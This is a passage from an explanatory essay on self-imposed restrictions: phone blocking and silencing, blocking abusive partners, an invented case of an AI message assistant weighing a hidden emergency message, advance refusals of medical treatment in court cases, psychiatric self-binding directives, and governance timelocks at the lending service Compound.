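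Android phones vary more in how they handle blocked contacts. They decline calls automatically, and Google's *Block or unblock a phone number* says that calls made during a block never appear in the call history, even after the owner lifts the block. Blocked callers cannot leave a voicemail if the owner uses visual voicemail, which lists messages on the screen. But Verizon's *Google Pixel 6a* guide says that blocked calls go to voicemail, while Vodafone's *Block phone number on your Google Pixel 10 Pro XL Android 16* says that the caller hears a busy signal. Google tells app developers that Android discards texts from blocked numbers, but its own messaging app moves a conversation to a "Spam and blocked" folder when the owner blocks and reports it.

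Silencing a call is milder than blocking the caller. On iPhones, a silenced call doesn't ring, but it goes to voicemail and still appears among recent calls, according to Which?'s *How to screen calls on iOS and Android to avoid scammers*.

| | Blocked number, iPhone | Blocked number, Android | Silenced unknown number, iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call** | Does not ring | Declined, with no entry in the call history | Does not ring, but appears among recent calls |
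| **Voicemail** | Saved without an alert | Depends on the phone and network | Caller can leave one |
| **Text** | Never arrives | Discarded, or possibly kept in a folder | Arrives, though a separate filter may hide it |

Blocking a contact can stop urgent news from ever arriving, whereas silencing a phone tends only to delay it. Someone who has silenced her phone for a meeting will see three missed calls when she next picks it up, and can ring back.

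A block does little to restrain the person who sets it. She can lift it in seconds, and on an iPhone she can call or text a blocked contact, such as a former partner, without lifting it. But lifting the block does not recover texts that her phone didn't deliver while it was in place.

### Exemptions for urgent callers

Phone makers have built several exemptions for urgent calls, but nearly all of them apply only to silenced calls, not to blocked numbers.

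A phone set to silence calls can let one through if the same person calls again quickly. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes this as an option in Focus, the feature that silences notifications, and the second call must come within three minutes. Google's *Limit interruptions with Modes & Do Not Disturb on Android* gives a limit of 15 minutes. A nurse who calls, checks on the patient and tries again ten minutes later will get through to an Android phone with the option switched on, but not to an iPhone. If her second call goes out through a different hospital line, it may be silenced on both.

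The owner can also choose contacts whose calls will always ring. This works well for a sister or a babysitter, but not for a paramedic using his own phone, because the owner has to save a number before she can exempt it. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* advises people to save the numbers of their doctor and their child's school. This is harder with hospitals, which can call from several numbers. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center gives patients at least six to save, covering reminders, general calls and separate surgery centres. In an online discussion among transplant patients, one person reported two calls from the Mayo Clinic's schedulers that did not show the clinic's name.

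An iPhone can instead ask unknown callers to state their reason for calling before it rings. A rescuer could do so in a sentence, if she stays on the line. In the forum thread *How's Screen Unknown Callers going so far?*, one iPhone user complained that the screening confused a delivery driver, who gave up.

Google's *New Android features keep you focused on what matters most* announced a test version of a feature that lets callers mark a call to a saved contact as urgent. A marked call can interrupt Do Not Disturb if the recipient allows it, but 9to5Google's *Google Phone beta rolling out ‘urgent’ Expressive Calling* found that both people apparently needed the test version of Google's phone app, which a hospital's desk phone would not have. Apple's software can also automatically identify notifications important enough to interrupt a Focus. Either approach could let through a convincing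 lie, like the invented emergencies that scammers use against bank customers.

Android never blocks calls from official emergency numbers such as 911. After the owner contacts emergency services, it also suspends all number blocking for a period set by the phone network, presumably so that a dispatcher or ambulance crew can call back from an ordinary number. iPhones turn off call screening for 24 hours after such contact.

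That suspension can let through calls that should stay blocked. In Pocketables' *Called 911 on my Pixel 8 Pro* (2024), a driver describes reporting a road hazard and then receiving spam calls. More than two hours passed before he found the notification that call blocking was off. The suspension could do more harm to a woman who calls 911 about a violent former partner, because his calls might ring through soon afterwards, when she is least able to cope with them. This danger is hypothetical, and an emergency call is still worth making. She could ask the dispatcher or a support worker to help her prepare for his calls.

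Blocking a contact or silencing unknown numbers does not stop government alerts, because networks broadcast them to every suitable phone in an area. Since the alerts go to everyone there, they can warn a county about a flood but are no use for telling a mother that her son has been in a car crash.

### Calls that people missed

On 18 October 2021 a hiker failed to return on time from Mount Elbert in Colorado, and someone worried called the authorities. The Lake County rescue team rang the hiker, who declined the call and did not respond to further calls and texts, according to Anchorage Daily News' *A hiker got lost in Colorado, then ignored rescuers’ calls* (2021). At least eight people went out on two searches, each lasting hours. The hiker spent the night on the mountain and got back safely the next morning. The Colorado Sun's *Pick up your phone, overdue Colorado hikers* (2021) reports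 that the hiker had not known about the search.

The hiker ignored the calls "because they didn't recognize the number", according to the rescue team, as quoted by Michigan Public (2021). The calls were not blocked, but a strict setting for unknown callers could have the same result. The hiker had not called 911, so the suspension that follows an emergency call would not have applied. A second call within a few minutes might have sounded on a silenced phone, but it would have come from the same unfamiliar number.

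A kidney transplant patient writing as rosemarya gave one of the few accounts in which a blocking setting stopped a medical call. She said in *Wait time pre-transplant?* that she missed a reply from the Mayo Clinic's 24-hour phone line because her phone blocked unknown callers. This had happened once in 15 years, and she reported no injury. She later wrote in *How does a local nephrologist work with a transplant team?* that her husband had missed a video consultation because his phone silenced unknown numbers.

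A hospital in Auckland had a kidney from a donor who had just died but could not reach the intended recipient, a patient called Veikoso. Dr Joanne O'Riordan left a Saturday night out to search old patient files for other phone numbers while the hospital prepared to offer the kidney to the next person on the list, NZ Herald reports. She also left messages and sent texts, because people sometimes ignore calls from strange numbers. The newspaper does not attribute the failed calls to a block, but the case explains why Transplant Living's *Receiving "the call"* tells patients to answer their phones day and night. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *How to Prevent Missed Calls on Your Smartphone* shows cancer patients how to unblock numbers.

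The delivery driver gave up at the screening message, so the customer had to wait a day for the parcel. The recorded harms from blocking, silencing or screening in these cases are a missed reply, a missed appointment and a late delivery. In none of them did someone miss news of an emergency because they had blocked one particular person.

That absence is weaker evidence than the lack of complaints about Singapore's bank locks. A bank customer knows when the bank has refused to release her money, but a person whose phone discarded a text may never find out, or may hear the news a day later from a relative and not connect the delay with the block.

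### Blocking an abusive partner

For people leaving an abusive relationship, blocking can stop threats and pleas from arriving at all hours. *How can I stay safe?*, a guide from the British domestic abuse charity SATEDA, advises people to block a former partner's number and social media accounts. It also advises them to keep track of all the communications they can, because courts need evidence. The two conflict if the phone does not deliver blocked texts. Someone who never receives a threat cannot take a screenshot of it or respond to it by staying somewhere else that night.

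The BC Society of Transition Houses' *How to Block Phone Numbers*, written for people experiencing abuse in Canada, suggests saving evidence before changing settings. It also advises considering whether the abuser is monitoring the phone and whether a change might lead to more violence. Readers can use another device or plan the change with an anti-violence worker. The University of Wolverhampton's *Blocking is not always the first step* gives similar advice about stalking and coercive control, warning that a sudden block may alert the other person, push them to another platform or make their behaviour less predictable. It adds that these risks don't mean someone should stay exposed to harm.

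An abuser may notice that his partner has blocked him. Apple's *Block calls and messages from certain people* says that a blocked person receives no notice of the block itself. But if she was sharing her location with him, he gets a notification that she has stopped. If he was using it to track her, he learns at once that something has changed, possibly on the day she leaves.

This advice comes from people who support victims. It includes no figures on how often a block provokes an abuser, how often a blocked message would have warned of an attack, or how much relief blocking brings. Without them, nobody can say whether blocking is generally safer than leaving the abuser unblocked.

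A muted archive, where the phone files his messages out of sight without an alert, would avoid some of these problems. She would keep the evidence, and he would have less reason to suspect a change. But no one would read a threat until she opened the archive, and knowing it is there may tempt her to open it late at night. Silencing a contact through Focus is a poor substitute because his messages still appear in her ordinary inbox.

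She could ask a friend or support worker to read the archive each day and tell her about threats, court dates and anything concerning the children, so that she doesn't have to read the rest. But that person has to read the abuse, may misjudge a veiled threat that she would have understood, and will sometimes be asleep when a threat arrives.

### A message about a child in hospital

In an invented example, Nadia tells the AI assistant that handles her messages to hide any message her former partner, Rob, sends in the next 90 days. She is not afraid of him, but his messages draw her into arguments that last all evening. On day 40, their six-year-old daughter, Ella, is staying with him. At 7pm he writes that Ella has had a severe asthma attack and is at the children's hospital, where the doctors need to know which medicines she takes. He adds that none of this would have happened if Nadia had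 not left, and begs her to call.

If the message is true, this is a genuine emergency. Ella is in danger, the restriction has 50 days to run, and Nadia would certainly have wanted to know. The assistant has at least four options:

| | If the message is true | If Rob made it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete it** | Nadia may not hear for hours | Rob gains nothing |
| **Show it whole** | She hears at once, along with the reproaches | Rob gets the contact he wanted |
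| **Pass on only the checked fact** | She hears after a short check and can call the hospital | The check may expose the lie |
| **Send it to her sister** | She hears once her sister reads it | Her sister can call Rob and find out |

Deleting the message follows Nadia's instruction exactly. The hospital might still call her, but probably from a number she has not saved, so she could miss that call too if her phone silences unknown callers. Showing her the whole text would be far better if Ella is ill, but it would also teach Rob that mentioning a hospital gets him past the restriction.

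The assistant should pass on only the checked facts that Nadia needs to protect Ella. It should look up the hospital's main number itself, in case Rob supplied a false one. If the hospital confirms that Ella is there, the assistant should tell Nadia where Ella is, what has happened and what the doctors need, but leave out Rob's blame and his plea. It should also say that the news came from Rob, because he is probably at the bedside and Nadia may want to prepare to see him.

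The check may well fail, because many hospitals would refuse to discuss a child with an unknown caller, let alone a program. After a few minutes without an answer, the assistant should tell Nadia that Rob says Ella is in hospital and that it could not confirm this. She can then call the ward, prove who she is and list the medicines without speaking to Rob.

If Rob invented the story, Nadia will have a fright and make a needless call. She may also end up talking to him, because once the hospital says that Ella is not there, she will want to know where her daughter is. Her sister could make that call instead, since she knows both of them and may recognise one of Rob's usual stories. But if the message is true and her sister is at the cinema when it arrives, she may not see it for two hours. The assistant could message her sister while it calls the hospital, and tell Nadia only the claim itself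 if neither has answered within ten minutes.

The earlier formula for weighing the two mistakes shows why it helps to release less of a message. Suppose keeping a true message from Nadia does 100 units of harm, showing her a false one in full does 10, and passing on only its central claim does 1 if it is false. The assistant should show the whole text only if the chance that it is true exceeds 10 in 110, or about 9%, but should pass on the claim if the chance exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. If Rob has lied so often that the chance is 5%, the assistant should keep his text hidden but tell her what he claims. These numbers are invented, and each false alarm would do more harm if Rob sent one every week. It would then make sense to let the sister check first.

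All of this depends on the message reaching the assistant. If Nadia blocks Rob's number on her iPhone, his texts never arrive, so she would need to let them through and have the assistant hide them.

The example would also change if Rob were violent. Even a true message could then be a lure, since following it would take her to where he was waiting. Her sister, a support worker or the police could arrange with the hospital for her to see Ella safely.

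### When a court has forbidden contact

Unlike a personal block, a court order against contact restricts the other person. The Deaf Hotline, which supports deaf people facing abuse, describes a protective order as a legal document meant to stop a partner from coming near, harming or harassing someone. It works only if the partner obeys it and the police are willing to enforce it.

Such an order is not a precommitment by the person it protects, because a judge sets the terms even if she asked for it. In some criminal cases, a court forbids contact without any request from her. She generally cannot cancel the order by changing her mind, and she cannot authorise her assistant to cancel it. An enforcer can consider what Nadia would have wanted when handling a personal block. With a court order, it must also follow the wording, which may allow messages about children, perhaps only through a lawyer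 or relative.

If Rob were under an order that allowed no contact, his message might breach it even if Ella really were in hospital. The assistant could still tell Nadia about Ella, because the order does not stop her from learning that her daughter is ill. It should not reply to Rob or arrange a meeting. It should keep the original message and the time it arrived, because the police or the court may need them.

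## Advance refusals of medical treatment read in the emergency room

An advance refusal is a competent adult's decision to refuse a named treatment in the future. It takes effect only once the patient can no longer decide, so a doctor who is unsure whether the patient meant it to cover the current emergency cannot ask. Nadia's assistant, by contrast, could tell Nadia what Rob claimed and let her choose.

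The woman with the $200 cap had not pictured her father in intensive care, and a sensible enforcer would have made an exception. But someone who refuses blood or resuscitation in advance has usually pictured herself close to death, so her refusal is useless to her if doctors set it aside because she is in that condition.

Withholding a treatment the patient would have wanted is a wrongful block, which can kill her. Giving her one she meant to refuse is a wrongful release, which can leave her living for years in a state she had tried to avoid.

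### A card in a purse

On 30 June 1979, a car carrying Georgette Malette hit a truck in Ontario. The crash killed her husband, and she reached hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily. According to the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the emergency doctor, David Shulman, had already ordered intravenous fluids when a nurse found a signed card in her purse. It identified her as a Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian denomination that believes the Bible forbids blood transfusions. On the card, she refused blood "under any circumstances" and listed substitutes she would accept, including one of the fluids Shulman had ordered.

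When Malette's blood pressure dropped sharply, Shulman transfused her anyway. Her daughter arrived about three hours later, confirmed that Malette would not want blood and signed a document forbidding it, but Shulman continued the transfusion.

He had several doubts. The card had no date or witness. He did not know whether Malette had since left her faith, whether relatives had pressed her to sign, or whether she had understood the risk. She might also have changed her mind if a doctor had told her she was about to die.

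Malette recovered, sued, and won $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without consent. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and may well have saved her life.

The appeal court upheld the award. Doctors may usually treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would want help, but they cannot assume this if she has already refused. The court dismissed Shulman's doubts as speculation. He had no evidence that Malette had changed her mind, and her carrying the card suggested that she had not. With real evidence against the card, he could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

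Shulman's lawyer also argued that a refusal should not count unless a doctor has first explained the danger. The court answered that Malette wrote the card for situations in which no doctor could explain anything to her, so its validity could not depend on such a conversation. A doctor who obeys such a card is safe from a lawsuit if the patient dies, because people who carry one accept the consequences. The patient therefore bears the risk that the card is out of date.

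This was a wrongful release, and the recorded harm was mental distress. Malette herself may have considered the harm much greater, since Jehovah's Witnesses believe that they lose eternal life by accepting blood.

### A refusal that no longer matched the patient

Shulman had wondered whether Malette might have left her faith. The patient in *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust*, an English case from 2003, had left hers. *Advance Decisions* (39 Essex Chambers, 2012) describes a young woman, known as AE, who had signed a printed form as a Jehovah's Witness, refusing blood in absolute and irrevocable terms. She later rejected that faith and became a Muslim, but she never formally cancelled the form.

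The judge, James Munby, allowed doctors to give her blood if she needed it. He held that her conversion had revoked the refusal by removing the assumption behind it. He also held that nobody can make an advance refusal irrevocable, and that a clause requiring written cancellation has no force. Following the form literally could have let her die for a religious rule she no longer accepted.

Under the Ontario ruling, a clear card stands unless there is evidence against it. Munby instead put the burden on those relying on the refusal to show by convincing evidence that it still applied, and he resolved any doubt in favour of keeping the patient alive. For a stranger with a card and no relatives to ask, the Ontario rule favours withholding blood, while Munby's may favour giving it.

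English law has since moved closer to the Ontario position. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, argues that anyone who doubts a refusal should first have to show a real reason. The court then decides what is more likely than not, even when a life is at stake.

A refusal can also fail to cover an emergency even when the patient's beliefs have not changed. In 1992 a woman known as Miss T signed a form refusing blood. Her baby was then stillborn, and she became critically ill and lost consciousness. Her father, who opposed the Jehovah's Witness faith, asked the court to allow a transfusion. According to The Independent, the first judge ruled that she had refused blood when she was not at risk, and that her refusal did not cover what followed. He also criticised the pressure from her mother, a fervent Witness.

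### Two men with tattoos

A "do not resuscitate" (DNR) order is an instruction to staff not to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if a patient's heart or breathing stops. *Knowledge and Attitude of the General Population About Do Not Resuscitate (DNR)* explains that a doctor issues the order after consulting the patient or someone close to them, and that it does not rule out other treatment. A person can get a "do not resuscitate" tattoo without consulting a doctor.

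*DNR Tattoos: A Cautionary Tale* (Cooper and Aronowitz, 2012) describes a 59-year-old man who came into hospital to have part of his leg amputated. Staff noticed the letters "D.N.R." tattooed on his chest, but he told them that he did want resuscitation. He had got the tattoo years earlier after losing a bet at poker. When staff suggested removing it, he declined because he did not think anyone would take it seriously.

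*An Unconscious Patient with a DNR Tattoo* (Holt, Sarmento and colleagues, 2017) describes a 70-year-old man who arrived unconscious at a Florida hospital with nobody who could speak for him. His chest was tattooed with the words "Do Not Resuscitate", with "Not" underlined, above what looked like his signature. The doctors at first decided not to follow the tattoo because they did not want to take an irreversible course while unsure. They gave him fluids, antibiotics, drugs to raise his blood pressure, and breathing support through a mask. Ethics consultants then advised them to honour the tattoo. Social workers found an official DNR order that matched it, and the man died without receiving CPR.

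The doctors made a good choice in treating the man while they checked whether his tattoo refusing treatment was sincere, even though it probably was. Suppose nine in ten such tattoos are sincere, letting a man die who wanted to live does 100 units of harm, and giving a few hours of unwanted fluids and oxygen does 2. Obeying the tattoo at once would then do 10 units of harm on average, and treating while checking would do 1.8. Given these harms, obeying at once would be better only if more than 98% of such tattoos were sincere.

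The comparison depends on having a mild treatment to give while waiting for more information. If the man's heart had stopped on arrival, only CPR could have kept him alive, and he had refused CPR. Shulman had the same problem once the fluids stopped working. A doctor cannot wait neutrally if the patient has refused the treatment that would keep her alive meanwhile.

### A sequence of questions for the doctor

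The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, turned the judges' reasoning into a set of tests. Sections 24 to 26, reproduced in full by the judge Poole (2025), in *Re AB*, give a doctor roughly these questions:

1. Can the patient make the decision now? If so, ask her, because the earlier refusal does not apply.
2. Did she make the refusal herself, aged 18 or over, when she was able to decide?
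3. Does it still stand? It does not if she withdrew it while she was able to, later gave someone a lasting power of attorney over the same treatment, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining her fixed decision.
4. Does it cover this treatment, and are any circumstances that she specified present?
5. If the treatment is keeping her alive, did she state in writing that the refusal applies even if her life is at risk? She and a witness must both have signed.
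6. Are there reasonable grounds for believing that something has happened which she did not anticipate, and which would have affected her decision?
7. If real doubt remains, has somebody asked the court? Until it decides, doctors may keep her alive and prevent a serious deterioration.

If the refusal passes every test, doctors must obey it as if the patient were awake and refusing treatment. Her family and doctors cannot overrule it just because they think it unwise.

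A doctor can often answer the first, fourth and fifth questions in a minute by looking at the patient and the document. To answer the others, the doctor usually has to ask someone who knows her. Poole advises doctors to contact family or friends even if the document looks sound, because it won't show whether she later changed her mind.

Under the sixth question, the law considers the purpose of a refusal as well as its wording. Suppose that Helen, who has motor neurone disease, signs a valid refusal of mechanical ventilation because she does not want to depend on a machine as her muscles fail. Three months later, while she is still working, a wasp sting causes a severe allergic reaction. She needs a ventilator for about a day and should then be as well as before. Her refusal, as worded, covers this. But if her husband says that she dreaded being kept on a ventilator permanently and never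 mentioned a short emergency, the doctor has reasonable grounds for ventilating her. The doctor should obey the refusal if her breathing fails because of the disease, or if she had written that it covered temporary emergencies.

Almost every emergency includes some detail that the patient did not foresee, so doctors who applied this test loosely could set aside nearly any refusal. The second half of the test prevents that. In *Re AB*, a man had received life-sustaining treatment for a year after a brain injury, and Poole considered whether this delay was an unanticipated circumstance. He concluded that knowing about it would only have made the man more determined to refuse.

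The formal requirements in the fifth question are deliberately strict. Ruck Keene describes a man who was frightened of his upcoming surgery and signed a letter refusing invasive treatment that would only prolong a greatly reduced life. Nobody had witnessed his signature, so the letter did not bind his doctors. It could still count as evidence of his wishes when others decided what was best for him.

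The Act also protects doctors who make an honest mistake. A doctor who treats the patient is liable only if he was satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal existed, and one who withholds treatment is protected if he reasonably believed that such a refusal existed. Shulman might have fared better under these rules, though Ruck Keene thinks a doctor's doubts should count only if he has tried to investigate them.

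### A document that failed most of the tests

Kitzinger (2025), who observes court hearings, describes a refusal that could have done serious harm if doctors had followed it literally. In August 2023 an 88-year-old Welsh woman signed a document that ruled out all hospital care, even if her life was in danger. A nurse working with a charity had drafted it at her home.

The woman's daughter later told the court that her mother had believed she had cancer, had refused to let the nurse read the document back to her, and had signed mainly to get the nurse out of the house. When the daughter asked at the time what she should do if her mother had a stroke, her mother told her to do whatever she thought right, but nobody added this to the document. The neighbour who signed as a witness had not been there.

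In March 2025 the woman went into hospital with abdominal pain. The local health board said it did not know about her advance refusal at the time. If staff had known about it and obeyed it, they might have left her at home. By November 2025 she was eating better in a nursing home and had been heard singing along to "Oh, Pretty Woman". That month a judge ruled the refusal invalid, mainly because she had gone along with hospital admissions and left such decisions to people she trusted.

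The charity replied that nobody had invited it to court to explain its practice, so the account of the signing comes largely from the daughter. The stroke question was a good one, though, and asking it about several different emergencies and writing down the answers would have shown where the document differed from the woman's wishes while she could still correct the document.

### When treatment continues for months

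Treating first and checking later can turn into ignoring the refusal. AB, the man in Poole's case, suffered his brain injury when his heart stopped in May 2024. About a month earlier, he had apparently signed a "living will", a common name for a document containing advance refusals. It ruled out tube feeding and other life-prolonging treatment if he had "bad brain damage" and was unlikely to manage without full-time care again or to regain the ability to decide for himself.

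That wording was safe in an emergency because no doctor could have known his long-term prognosis in the first few hours. The refusal therefore did not stop anyone from trying to save him. It was meant to apply later, when his chances of recovery were clear.

The delay came afterwards. Friends had witnessed the document, but his doctors did not see it until late August. The hospital trust then thought it invalid and wrongly recorded that he had emerged from his disorder of consciousness. His family suspected that the document was forged or that someone had pressed him to sign it. According to an expert witness, after about November 2024 he had no realistic prospect of emerging, but the court did not rule until June 2025. Its ruling left the question of forgery open. Kitzinger reports that the family eventually dropped the forgery claim, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026)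 records that doctors stopped treatment once the refusal took effect.

Poole criticised the trust for not going to court itself. He wrote that the law lets doctors continue treatment while a court decides, but that this is no reason to delay asking the court. In another case he had ruled within hours of the doctors learning of a refusal.

Ruck Keene gives a second example of prolonged treatment. A hospital fed Brenda Grant by tube for 22 months against her advance refusal, and later paid her family £45,000 to settle their claim.

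Literal reading can also keep someone alive against his wishes. Ruck Keene describes XB, a man with motor neurone disease who could communicate only by moving his eyes. XB refused in advance to have life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. The form, downloaded from the internet, had a box marked "valid until", and a professional had filled in a date without discussing it with him. By the time the case reached court, XB seemed unable to communicate any decision, so he could not make a new refusal. The hearing ended one day before the date on the form. The judge found that XB had never agreed to a time limit, so his refusal remained valid.

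### Living wills mistaken for orders not to resuscitate

In an emergency, a doctor may mistake a living will for a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. People who sign an American living will typically refuse life-prolonging treatment only if they become terminally ill or permanently unconscious, whereas a DNR order applies as soon as the heart stops. Even under a literal reading, someone who has signed only a living will and has a treatable heart attack should therefore get full emergency care, including CPR.

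Many clinicians misunderstood living wills and DNR orders in a series of American surveys called TRIAD. In *TRIAD III* (2012), Mirarchi, Costello and colleagues showed doctors at teaching hospitals an invented living will and asked whether the patient should be resuscitated. Only 22% of the 768 respondents correctly answered that a patient with a typical living will should have full treatment. Only 36% understood that a patient with a DNR order should receive full care apart from resuscitation.

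Adding a description of the patient's illness and symptoms raised the share of correct readings by 21%, and stating whether to attempt resuscitation raised it further. But when the added instruction was "DNR", doctors made worse choices about other treatment.

The survey *TRIAD II* (Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues, 2009) asked 150 ambulance staff about a living will. Ninety per cent read it as a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, and 92% took such an order to mean comfort care or care for the dying.

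These figures measure doctors' answers about invented patients, not deaths. The doctors chose to take part, and a clinician at a real bedside can ask a colleague or a relative. But the mistake is simple and common enough to be worrying. A person who signs a living will to avoid years on a feeding tube could lose the chance of surviving a heart attack at 60.

*The importance of reliable information exchange in emergency practices* describes a case in which paramedics had already started CPR on an old patient when a care-home nurse told them that the medical record contained a DNR clause. This was a misunderstanding, and it was discovered in time.

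Emergency physicians seem to encounter advance refusals in only a small share of cardiac arrests outside hospital. *Termination of prehospital resuscitative efforts* covers 1,275 patients for whom an emergency physician decided whether to attempt resuscitation. Physicians knew of a DNR order in 38 of these cases and began resuscitation in two of them.

### Whose wishes count

The hardest cases involve patients who can still speak but can no longer decide about their care. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed one such patient, Margo, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). She had Alzheimer's disease and seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had formally refused treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia.

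Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should obey the refusal of treatment that Margo, a woman with dementia, had made while competent. People care about pleasant experiences, but they also have what he called critical interests, which are concerns about what makes their lives good as a whole. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around these interests. He thought Margo could no longer judge what made her life good as a whole, so her last competent judgment should govern even if she now enjoyed each day.

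Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people often know little about living with dementia and may wrongly assume that it is miserable. By the time they can learn otherwise, they can no longer revise the document. She also doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposed about whether their life forms a coherent whole. Withholding antibiotics would affect Margo as she is now, when she enjoys the sandwiches, and Dresser thought that doctors should give great weight to her present interests.

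A defender of Dworkin can point out that the law also lets people make badly informed choices about treatment they need today. The Ontario court took this view when it enforced Malette's card without asking what she had known about the risks. But Malette could have torn up her card at any time before the crash, whereas Margo would have lost the ability to revoke her refusal while she could still enjoy her life.

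The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, such as helping others or staying close to their family, long after they lose the ability to plan. If so, their present selves have critical interests, as their earlier selves did.

English law takes a position between Dworkin and Dresser. Mrs W, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's, was bleeding internally from a stomach tumour. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses, blood transfusions and capacity* explains that she might live another five to ten years with blood and surgery, but she had formally refused blood in 2001. Since losing capacity, she had sometimes said she would accept a transfusion, according to Kitzinger. In *Re PW*, the judge, Poole (2021), held that words and actions can undo a refusal even after the patient has lost the capacity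 to withdraw it. They must be clearly inconsistent with the refusal being the patient's fixed decision, so an ambiguous remark is not enough.

Kitzinger dislikes this rule. She has refused all life-sustaining treatment for herself unless she is able to consent to it, and she is more afraid that doctors will fail to apply her refusal at all than that they will apply it where she did not intend it. She wants her present decisions to overrule anything she might say if she develops dementia.

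A reader of her article gave an example that supports that worry. The reader's mother had written a refusal of hospital treatment, but as her dementia progressed she became unusually compliant and agreed when a doctor suggested admission. When she was reminded of what she had written, she immediately changed her answer. A court might have taken her first answer as evidence against the refusal, although she seems to have just been agreeing with whoever spoke last.

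Dresser's case is strongest for someone like Margo, who shows day after day that she enjoys living. It is weaker for an unconscious crash victim, who is expressing no present wish that could conflict with the refusal on her card. Other patients fall between these two cases because they agree to treatment only once, when asked by a confident doctor in a hurry. If their illness allows time, it would be better to ask them again later, in different words and with someone they know in the room.

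### Psychiatric directives that ask for treatment

Unlike Malette's card, which refused treatment, a psychiatric self-binding directive requests it. A person with a recurring mental illness asks staff, while she is well, to treat her or admit her to hospital during a future episode even if she refuses at the time. This is closer to Ulysses' instruction to his crew than an ordinary advance refusal is, because she expects to be conscious and to object mistakenly.

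Like a spending cap, an advance directive can do harm when it is followed too literally. Suppose Maya, who has bipolar disorder, knows that her manic episodes begin with sleeplessness. She asks her doctors to admit her if she sleeps less than four hours a night for three nights, whatever she says at the time. Two years later she has a newborn and meets the condition within a week. An examination would show that she is tired, not manic, but a psychiatrist who reads only the directive would separate a healthy mother from her child. But a directive that let her veto admission by sounding reasonable would fail in the episodes she most fears.

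Dutch law has provided for self-binding directives since 2008. Ruck Keene explains that in England and Wales an advance decision can only refuse treatment, so an advance request for treatment is evidence of the patient's wishes but does not bind doctors. Mental health law can override many refusals. It gives more protection to an advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy, but doctors may still give the treatment if it is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or, provided it is not irreversible, to prevent a serious deterioration. Because Parliament wrote this emergency exception into the law, patients can take it into account when they write the refusal.

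Gergel, Das and colleagues analysed written survey answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021). About 82% favoured self-binding directives, and most of these said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Another 12% were against, citing practical problems, human rights or the view that their thinking during an episode was still valid. The respondents had volunteered for a British online survey and were judging an idea, so the figures do not show how they would feel if staff restrained them because of a directive they had signed.

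There is better evidence for psychiatric advance directives in general, which mostly record a patient's preferences and do not necessarily bind her. In a French trial by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness either received usual care or were invited to write a directive with help from someone who had experienced mental illness. Over the following year, 27% of those invited to write one were admitted compulsorily, compared with 40% of the others. The conversations with the helper may have mattered as much as the document. The trial did not test whether overriding a patient's later refusal helps.

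Self-binding also assumes that the person is well when she signs. Schelling worried that the wrong self might act first. The 2012 paper from 39 Essex Chambers describes a case where this happened, that of E, a 32-year-old woman with extremely severe anorexia. In 2011 she reluctantly accepted tube feeding for three months, hoping to gain enough weight for doctors to judge her capable of refusing it in future. She then signed a document refusing tube feeding and life support if she was close to death. She added that if her behaviour later seemed to contradict it, nobody should treat this as a change of mind.

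A judge later found that E had probably lacked the capacity to make the refusal, although her lawyer and several doctors had thought otherwise at the time. He said that a decision that serious, by someone with her history, needed a full assessment of her capacity on the day she signed, but nobody had done one.

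## Waiting periods in blockchain finance: Compound and Beanstalk

Groups also restrict their own later choices. The people who govern Compound, an online lending service, had agreed that no change to its rules could take effect in less than a week. In September 2021, one of their changes caused the service to give money away by mistake, and the same agreement kept them from correcting it for more than a week. Unlike an unconscious patient with a card in her purse, Compound's members could say what they wanted during the emergency, and they did so by voting.

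### How a group makes itself wait

Compound is a lending system made of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Lenders deposit cryptocurrency in the contracts, and borrowers take loans against cryptocurrency that they leave as security. The contracts automatically pay anyone who meets their conditions, and no person approves the payments or can stop one.

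People can still change the contracts by voting. Compound issues a token called COMP, which people can buy and sell, and holders vote in proportion to how many tokens they have. According to Compound's documentation, a proposal goes through two days of review and three days of voting. To pass, it needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes. It then enters the timelock, a contract that holds every approved change for another two days. The whole process takes at least a week.

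The security firm OpenZeppelin reviewed the timelock when Compound's developers added it. Until then, administrators could make changes instantly. OpenZeppelin (2019) explained that a compulsory wait would let users see each change coming and withdraw their money first if they disliked it or thought criminals had taken over.

This is a precommitment by Elster's definition, since the group gives up the option of changing its rules immediately. The wait guards against haste, as a spending cap does. It also guards against the possibility that the "later self" that wants to change the rules is a different set of people, a danger that an individual does not face but a group does when its votes can be bought.

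In February 2020 researchers warned Maker, another lending service, that an attacker could seize control of it with borrowed votes. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) reports that Maker switched on a 24-hour wait two weeks later. In July 2024 a proposal at Compound, linked to a large investor known as Humpy, would have moved 499,000 COMP into an outside contract. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that he had borrowed some of his votes from Compound itself. Because votes at Compound don't take effect instantly, other members had time to bargain. They threatened to put the timelock under the control of a small committee, and the two sides agreed to cancel both proposals.

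### Compound's mistake, day by day

Proposal 62, which members had approved by 729,781 votes to none, took effect on 29 September 2021. It changed how Compound distributes COMP, its reward for lenders and borrowers, and fixed some older bugs. Tyler Loewen, who wrote the proposal, said in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* that it had run on a test network for nearly a month without trouble.

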